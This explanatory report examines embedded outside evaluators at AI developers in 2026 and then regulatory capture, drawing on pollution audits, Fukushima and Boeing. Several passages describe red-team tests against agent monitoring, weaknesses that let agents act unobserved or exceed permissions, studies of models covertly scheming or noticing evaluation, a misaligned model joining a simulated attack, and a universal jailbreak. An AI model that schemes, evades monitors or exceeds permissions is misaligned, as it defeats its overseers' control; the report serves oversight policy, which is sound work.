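In an embedded assessment, an AI developer lets people who work for somebody else come inside the company to look for faults. Unlike these assessors, the reviewers who visit nuclear plants for WANO come from the industry they examine. Embedded assessors do the work of inspectors, but with the company's consent, as partners would. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, worked inside AI companies in this way in 2026, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to admit outsiders more widely.

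Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe how outside assessors could work inside AI companies. Most of them belong to GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy. They think an evaluator should have about the same access as an employee who does similar work.

### What evaluators can learn from the inside

Most outside evaluators test a model through an API, which lets them send it requests from their own computers. They learn how the model responds but little about how its developer uses and supervises it. An evaluator embedded in the company can try to get past the live monitoring system, read logs of earlier incidents and ask engineers where they think the system is weak. A developer could build a copy of the system for outsiders to test remotely, but it would soon be out of date because developers keep changing their models, tools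 and permissions.

Evaluators working inside a company can also examine a model before its training is finished. Apollo Research points out that people who test only the finished model assume they could still detect scheming, meaning the model's covert pursuit of a goal its developer did not intend. Apollo is very uncertain, but argues that scheming is probably much easier to detect in versions saved during training. According to Charnock and colleagues, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. This shows how much a model's behaviour can change during training, but not that a finished model would hide what an earlier version revealed.

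A company's own tests may also miss problems. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Outside assessors using different tests would have had another chance to notice it.

One of companies' two main worries about letting evaluators in is that they will take trade secrets to a rival. Company-owned laptops and limits on what leaves the building can protect files, but not what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

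The other worry is legal. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An assessor's report could likewise be used as evidence against the company that invited the assessor, a serious prospect for OpenAI now that California is suing it. Developers that refuse to let assessors in avoid this risk, so a voluntary scheme puts the more open companies at a disadvantage.

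### Seven questions to settle in advance

Charnock and colleagues list seven matters that a developer and its evaluators should settle before work begins. Their recommendations concern risks from AI that developers use internally.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what the agents can do, and the alignment of models | All three at a minimum |
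| How do they gather information? | Testing systems, talking to staff and reading documents | All three, with access equal to that of staff doing comparable work |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, until they finish agreed tests, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If a continuous presence is not yet feasible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
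| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand, and let evaluators control what they write |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | The senior employee, then the board |

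If evaluators ask for more information, the developer should provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing. It should also publish its response to their recommendations, with a timetable for those it accepts and an explanation for those it rejects.

An invented example shows how much the length of an assessment matters. Suppose a faulty setting leaves some agents unmonitored for two weeks, and evaluators visit for three weeks in every 13. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time, the chance that it overlaps with a visit is

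(2 + 3)/13 ≈ 0.38, or 38%.

Continuous assessors would always be present when a fault occurred, though they could still miss it. With one three-week visit a year, the chance that evaluators are present during a fault falls to 5/52, or about 10%. They might still find an old fault in the logs, but only if the company recorded what the unmonitored agents did.

Unannounced visits would make it harder for a company to tidy up beforehand, but they are difficult to arrange at an AI laboratory, which may need time to vet visitors and prepare equipment for them. If evaluators are always on site, surprise is mostly unnecessary, but they may lose some independence after sharing an office with their hosts for years. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' off-site coworkers periodically review their findings.

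The authors also want evaluators to be able to take grave, unresolved concerns to a government, but they accept that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. Until it is arranged, the developer's own board would usually decide what to do about a serious fault, and evaluators would put pressure on the developer mainly through their public report.

### Three assessments in 2026

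In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. There seems to have been no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a fault. In this case Anthropic cooperated, and corrected one fault within 24 hours of METR identifying it. METR published the findings in its Frontier Risk Report, subject to the report's redaction terms.

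The investigation at OpenAI in July and August was a response to the Hugging Face incident. METR provided two employees and a contractor, according to CNBC (2026), and Redwood Research also took part. The investigators had planned two days on site but stayed for six to clear up questions about the data and fill gaps in it. The material included roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. This was too much for a small team to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The computing for the analysis cost about $400,000.

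The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report did explain how much the redactions mattered, which helped readers decide how far to trust it.

METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system in a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that could not leave the premises.

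The two reviews of monitoring, at Anthropic and OpenAI, found weaknesses that could have let agents act unobserved or exceed their permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. They assessed OpenAI's system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, but the public got only a broad summary, on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. The pilot probably improved OpenAI's monitoring, but it gave outsiders little evidence of how good it now was.

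### The promises of September

Dario Amodei announced in September that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He described a permanent external team with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact confidential material from the team's findings but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. He considered such evaluators essential for verifying that developers follow the safety practices they describe in public.

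On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, but neither company appears to have since announced an agreement with named evaluators.

Anthropic soon named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first partner. CNBC reports that Faculty employees will work inside Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. Anthropic will pay for this work itself for now. It was also talking to METR and other non-profit evaluators about trying out "elements" of embedded evaluation. These first steps fall short of the permanent external team that Amodei described.

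### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October, before OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators, three of its former safety researchers said the company had dismissed them the previous week. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, believed their contact with outside safety organisations was a factor. The third, Jasmine Wang, warned that the dismissals would frighten others who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

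Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his account of his firing. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say which conversation it objected to and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

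Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In their open letter, the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

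OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what their letter described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It declined to discuss the details, saying it generally keeps them private in employment matters.

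The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Whoever is right, the case could affect embedded assessments, because assessors depend on staff who feel free to answer their questions. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If employees can't tell which answers might get them fired, they are safest saying very little.

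A written rule would help both OpenAI and its employees. It could specify which questions employees may answer, require them to record any sensitive material they show an assessor, and protect them if they follow the procedure. OpenAI could then point to a specific violation, and an employee who had followed the procedure could prove it.

### OpenAI's agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a different task:

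- Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to date based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI does after training, according to ITPro.
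- Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they learn, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo has published more detail than the others, so its agreement is the easiest to compare with the September promises. Altman and Amodei promised the same kind of access, and the table uses Amodei's description because it is fuller.

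| Subject | September promise | Agreement with Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the developer follows its stated safety practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months, with a team of six |
| Systems and data | Permissions similar to those of internal risk assessors | Selected models, data and code |
| Contact with staff | Similar to that of internal risk assessors | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
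| Redaction | Confidential material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | The same principle, though OpenAI may remove evidence behind a conclusion |

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. The start date was not yet known when the agreement became public.

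Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish two reports on its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not answer.

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs, or if OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that weakens its conclusions.

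This rule can keep a mistaken remark out of a public report. It becomes a problem when OpenAI also controls the logs that could confirm the remark. Apollo might then know about a serious fault but be able to tell readers only that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal makes it harder for OpenAI to hide the disagreement completely. METR and Redwood had no comparable protection for redactions in their summer pilot.

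METR can set its own priorities and revise its tests as it goes, but only within one training run and with agreed access and resources. However much it learns about that run, it could miss problems in others. The chosen run is still a sensible place to start because it is OpenAI's largest of its kind.

### What the critics want

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to speak to employees. None would be able to read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports her objections and Korbak's view that Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" the company now wanted to abandon quietly.

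OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could get statements from the company about what they learned informally. An OpenAI employee also described the access as deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

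Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing capable assessors, but thinks the agreements plainly fall short of Altman's commitment of 12 September. OpenAI's announcement did not mention that commitment, and Mowshowitz takes the omission as a sign that the company may be retreating. He hopes the company will treat the pilot as a step towards fuller access.

The critics have the better case on the wording of the promise, because few employees need permission to speak to most of their colleagues. OpenAI can still reasonably begin with narrower access while it learns how to protect its secrets, but it should say when it plans to widen that access. A second round with the same restrictions would be much harder to defend as a pilot.

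### The Forum's conditions and Apollo's argument

OpenAI is right that there is no settled standard, and Anthropic made the same point in September. OpenAI did have a published set of demands to work from, though. More than 100 people, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) by the time it signed its own agreements. The letter, dated 18 September, has five conditions:

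1. Evaluators are independent of the developer and control what they write. The developer does not own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Developers use several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Developers have limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
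4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI comes closest to meeting the Forum's condition on variety, with four organisations that use different methods. Access is where it falls furthest short, since Apollo must work with selected material and approved staff. Apollo's terms on redaction are fairly close to the third condition, but the attestation requirement adds a filter that the Forum did not propose.

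Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment closely resembles contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests it values its independence, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, so its work differs from a public audit. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty raises a similar question, because the Forum would want to know whether Accenture has other significant business with Anthropic.

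Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would respect the ban on retaliation until an assessor publishes something damaging and then asks for access again. The ban also protects only the evaluators. After the dismissals, the employees who speak to them seem to need protection at least as much.

Apollo's own argument is mainly about technical access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) says that tests of a model's outputs are useful for a preliminary assessment, but evaluators who look for deception need deeper access to the model. By that measure, the November agreement is a real advance, because Apollo will get versions of models saved during training, relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour, none of which an ordinary API test would include. The agreement's weak points are that OpenAI chooses what to provide and Apollo has limited freedom to report what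 staff tell it.

### What an international body could take over

An international body could start by writing a standard contract. Each assessor now negotiates separately with a company that has far more money and staff, and may have to accept restrictions to get access. If several governments supported one set of terms on access, redaction and contact with employees, a developer that wanted exceptions would have to explain them. Assessors' reports would also be easier to compare.

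It could also vet assessors and set waiting periods before they join a rival. California has begun something similar with a law that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Training more assessors may be just as important, because METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Continuous teams of six at five developers would need 30 people, more than half of METR's workforce, not counting staff for other evaluations.

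The body might help most by holding the reports that companies will not publish. With METR's unredacted findings from Anthropic and the 61-page report on OpenAI, its staff could look for faults that the two monitoring systems share and warn other developers without naming either company. They could also send someone back to check the fixes. Developers would have to trust the body with dangerous information, so it would need very good security from the start.

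Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check whether developers respect agreed limits on training or on the use of AI to build more AI. An overseer would then get regular evidence from people who understand the systems. However, staff who speak openly to someone helping them repair a monitor may be more careful with someone looking for violations. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that employees might censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions out of their sight.

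Outside assessors need the developer's consent, which limits their work in ways that better contracts cannot fix. A developer can refuse to take part, choose a training run it expects to look good, or let an agreement expire after a bad report. Assessors can find faults in what the company shows them and may notice that something is missing, but they have no right to search another building. A secret military project is very unlikely to invite them.

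Nuclear inspectors also depend on consent, but it comes from the state, which accepts the inspection system by treaty. The state can object to an individual inspector and send officials to accompany the team. The operator of a plant therefore does not get to decide each year whether inspectors may return, whereas OpenAI can decide after four months whether to let Apollo return.

Even if an AI company agreed to admit an international body's staff, a US government order like the one that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June could keep most of them out.

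## Regulatory capture and complacency

An international body with a legal right to enter OpenAI's offices would still need the company's data and the help of its engineers. Regulators in other industries have had strong legal powers and hardly used them, some because they had come to serve the companies they oversaw, and others because they sincerely believed that nothing was wrong.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company has not captured a regulator if its lobbying fails or if it persuades the regulator to drop a useless rule. The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account was mainly concerned with established firms that want strict rules to keep out competitors. By contrast, most of the experts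 Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that AI companies would get rules that were too weak, or no rules at all.

Regulators can become complacent without any influence from industry. Officials with a public budget, no friends in the industry and no hope of a job there can still believe that a danger is under control because nothing has gone wrong yet. Independent funding protects them from some kinds of capture, but it does not correct a mistaken belief they share with the companies.

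### Five channels of capture

An AI overseer will find it hardest to avoid depending on companies for information. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies have a stake in the advice they give. A company can answer slowly, leave things out or offer its most flattering examples. One of Wei's interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had published little about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. An outsider could look for this kind of capture by counting the requests that a company refused and checking how many of the overseer's conclusions rest on material that nobody else has verified.

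Financial influence is easier to trace, and the telling sign is that verdicts become more favorable as more business is at stake. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts how Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that found the pattern in credit ratings. The study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency probably had more business to lose.

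Staff also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have helped the company. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much such moves matter in AI policy. A former company engineer may also make an excellent inspector. Researchers could look for capture by comparing how inspectors treated a company in the year before joining it with how their colleagues treated it that year.

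A shared outlook can lead to capture without anyone doing anything improper. Wei's interviewees described officials who deferred to engineers because engineers "build" AI, or who wanted to be close to a fashionable chief executive. This leaves no payment or job offer to find, so an overseer would have to test for it. It could give the same anonymised evidence to its own staff and to safety experts from another industry, and see whether its staff were consistently more forgiving.

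Finally, companies may write the standards. A company that defines the harm or designs the test can affect every later inspection without having to influence an inspector directly. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, thought large companies might want the law to codify what they already do, so that only their competitors would have to spend more. A simple check is to ask what each leading company would need to change to comply. If none would need to change anything, the standard may only describe existing practice.

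### How much influence companies have on AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024, none with current employees of companies that develop general-purpose AI. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, as an important channel of influence. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and industry's influence on academic research came up in ten. Even so, most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

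*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns included the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and companies' violation or contentious interpretation of existing laws. But the articles are a sample of what people wrote about industry influence, so they probably favour the more controversial cases. The count also does not show how often the companies got what they wanted.

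There is also evidence against the popular theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of similar length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The analysis covers only public comments, and a company that can arrange a private meeting may not need to cite evidence in them. The paper also reviews earlier studies of other fields, which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had a disproportionate effect on the final rules.

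AI companies are trying to influence policy. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Proving capture is harder, because people disagree about which AI rules would serve the public. Wei's interviewees named 14 goals for regulation.

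### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how money affects oversight comes from a study in Gujarat, an industrial state in India where a court had required highly polluting plants to submit annual audits since 1996. The plants in the study chose and paid private auditors. Auditors needed a licence, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for filing a false report. Despite these safeguards, many audits cost less than the required measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

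Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They chose about half at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
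- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

If the engineers picked readings independently, they would have had about an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten that an auditor had falsified (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

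Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest people.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors standard across the state in 2015.

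The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. It does show that licences, limits on repeat business and the threat of disqualification were not enough while the plant still picked and paid its auditor. The suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit is also a warning sign. An AI overseer could look for a similar cluster of test results just under the level at which a developer has promised stricter safeguards.

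### Who pays AI evaluators

AI companies generally choose their evaluators, and several of those evaluators have ties to the companies similar to those between auditors and the firms they audited in Gujarat. Accenture, whose staff are to work inside Anthropic as evaluators, also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. A similar arrangement compromised Arthur Andersen, though nobody has shown that this one has affected an evaluation.

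An evaluator can depend on a company without accepting fees. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because it has access to their unreleased models and to computing power it does not fully pay for. It also shares a research centre with some of the developers' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. METR deserves credit for publishing this, because readers can take these ties into account when they judge its reports.

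Companies also control how much time outside evaluators get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its public release and got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators follow says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a law requiring outside evaluations would change this.

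Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to move on to another company after a set period.

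This would copy two of the changes made in Gujarat, the choice of auditor and the source of payment. To copy the third, the fund would need to pay a second team to repeat a sample of the first team's tests. The comparison is imperfect because engineers know how to measure sulphur dioxide, while two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. The fund also could not force a company to admit auditors, whereas a plant in Gujarat that refused an audit could lose its water and electricity.

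### Fukushima and the regulator that waited

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission to investigate the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) blames the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission described the relationship between TEPCO and Japan's nuclear safety agency as regulatory capture.

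The agency knew that the plant needed stronger structures to meet new guidelines but let TEPCO decide when to act. By March 2011, TEPCO had done none of this work on the three reactors that later melted down. The regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power. The agency knew that TEPCO had no measures to reduce that risk but did not require any. The commission also found that a second regulator had told operators they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

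The officials therefore knew what they needed to know, unlike an AI overseer from whom a company withholds information. The agency belonged to the same bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power, so strict enforcement would have obstructed its own ministry's policy. Governments that invest heavily in AI companies while regulating them will have a similar conflict of interest.

Part of the problem the commission described was complacency. Its chairman wrote that a mindset had kept the industry from learning from Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and he attributed it to Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. But national culture is a weak explanation, since eight years later an American inquiry found a regulator too close to a manufacturer.

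### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checks on its behalf. They answer to the FAA for this work, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing's 737 MAX went into service in 2017 after this kind of review. Two of the aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

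In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee documented several cases in which authorised Boeing employees did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the company did not adequately change the design.

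Boeing had also learned that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. The committee called it inexcusable that Boeing did not disclose this, but acknowledged that no rule had required it to.

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and not everyone thought delegation was the problem. In January 2020 a panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that the certification system was effective and should be improved, not replaced. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation is riskier when a system is new and can bring down an aircraft, especially if the manufacturer is in a hurry, so regulators most need to do their own checks in those cases.

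AI oversight already resembles this arrangement, since developers run most of the tests on their own models. An overseer could require the employees who run these tests to report serious doubts directly to it. They would need legal protection, because the FAA's experience suggests that an official duty alone may not outweigh loyalty to an employer.

### Tests and promises that do not bind

Government testing can reassure the public without giving the government control. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting past OpenAI's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak gave access to GPT-5.5's most dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not verify the final version, and Transformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation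 to follow the institute's advice. GPT-5.5 may have been safe to release, but people who heard that the government had tested it could easily have assumed the government had also approved it.

Promises to a government can have the same effect. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions about whether public evidence showed it had kept its commitments. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

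These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no public evidence, and they counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures quiet, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. But the White House had created no way to check compliance, so almost two years after the first commitments, nobody outside the companies could say how far the signatories had kept them. The public may learn little more from the White House accord of September 2026, because its auditors report to company boards.

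A company can also withdraw a public promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It offered published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

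The argument is serious, and a pause by Anthropic alone might well have achieved little. But competition was already well known in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and the company that stood to lose by keeping the pledge also decided that it no longer made sense. A government or international body that had relied on the pledge would have had no say in that decision. Regulators who adopt a company's safety policy as their standard should therefore write its text into law, so that the company cannot change the rule by revising the policy.

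### Complacency among honest overseers

A long run without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose that developers have released 50 powerful models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 2% chance of one, the chance of such a clean record would still have been

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

An overseer therefore could not use the record to rule out a 2% risk of catastrophe, which few people would accept. The record is even less informative if the next model is much more capable than the first 50.

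Test results can create false confidence too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether an evaluation reveals much about a model's behavior outside the settings tested. He also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. An overseer would be complacent to assume the same of later models without testing them.

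An overseer can test its staff for complacency by giving them a model or safety report with a serious fault and counting how many notice. It can also record its predictions and compare them with later incidents. Another sign of complacency is reviewers questioning every alarming result but accepting reassuring ones with little support. METR avoided this when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but said the original evidence for it was inadequate.

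### Hassabis's standards body and Amodei's agency

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most advanced AI models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the US financial industry funds and the government supervises. TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI expressed support within a day. In a June essay, Amodei had argued for a federal agency similar to the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models.

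| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The AI laboratories | Presumably Congress, through taxes or fees set by law |
| Authority | Voluntary review up to 30 days before release; later, models would have to pass to enter the US market | Statutory power to block unsafe models |
| Control | A board with a majority of independent technical experts, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives | Government officials |
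| Main exposure to capture | Companies provide the money and some of the board, and could influence the tests | Lobbying, political pressure and jobs in industry for former officials |

The risk of capture under Hassabis's funding plan depends partly on how contributions are set. If companies could choose how much to give each year, they could punish the body for a strict decision by giving less. They would have less leverage if the law required every frontier developer to pay a fixed share of its revenue. Company representatives on the board could still argue for tests that their own models pass easily, even if they cannot outvote the independent members.

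Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. He also warns that a process limited to companies may solve their problems while letting governments appear to act. Hassabis does intend the tests to become compulsory once they prove reliable, though the companies that pay for the body might not agree on when that is.

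Amodei's agency would have authority from the start, but Boeing's history with the FAA shows that legal power does not guarantee independence. An agency short of engineers might delegate tests to the developers it oversees. It could also face pressure from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, health care companies, universities and others whose interests AI threatens might try to use a central regulator to protect themselves from competition.

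Of the two, Amodei's agency seems better protected against the companies' influence, because it would not need their money or permission to act. It is also harder to create. Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Hassabis's body could start sooner and build expertise, provided its founders settle the funding and the date for compulsory tests before the companies get used to a voluntary system.

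### Expertise and the cost of distance

Excluding everyone with industry ties from oversight could reduce capture, but it might leave few competent people to do the work. The world has only a few dozen organisations that evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

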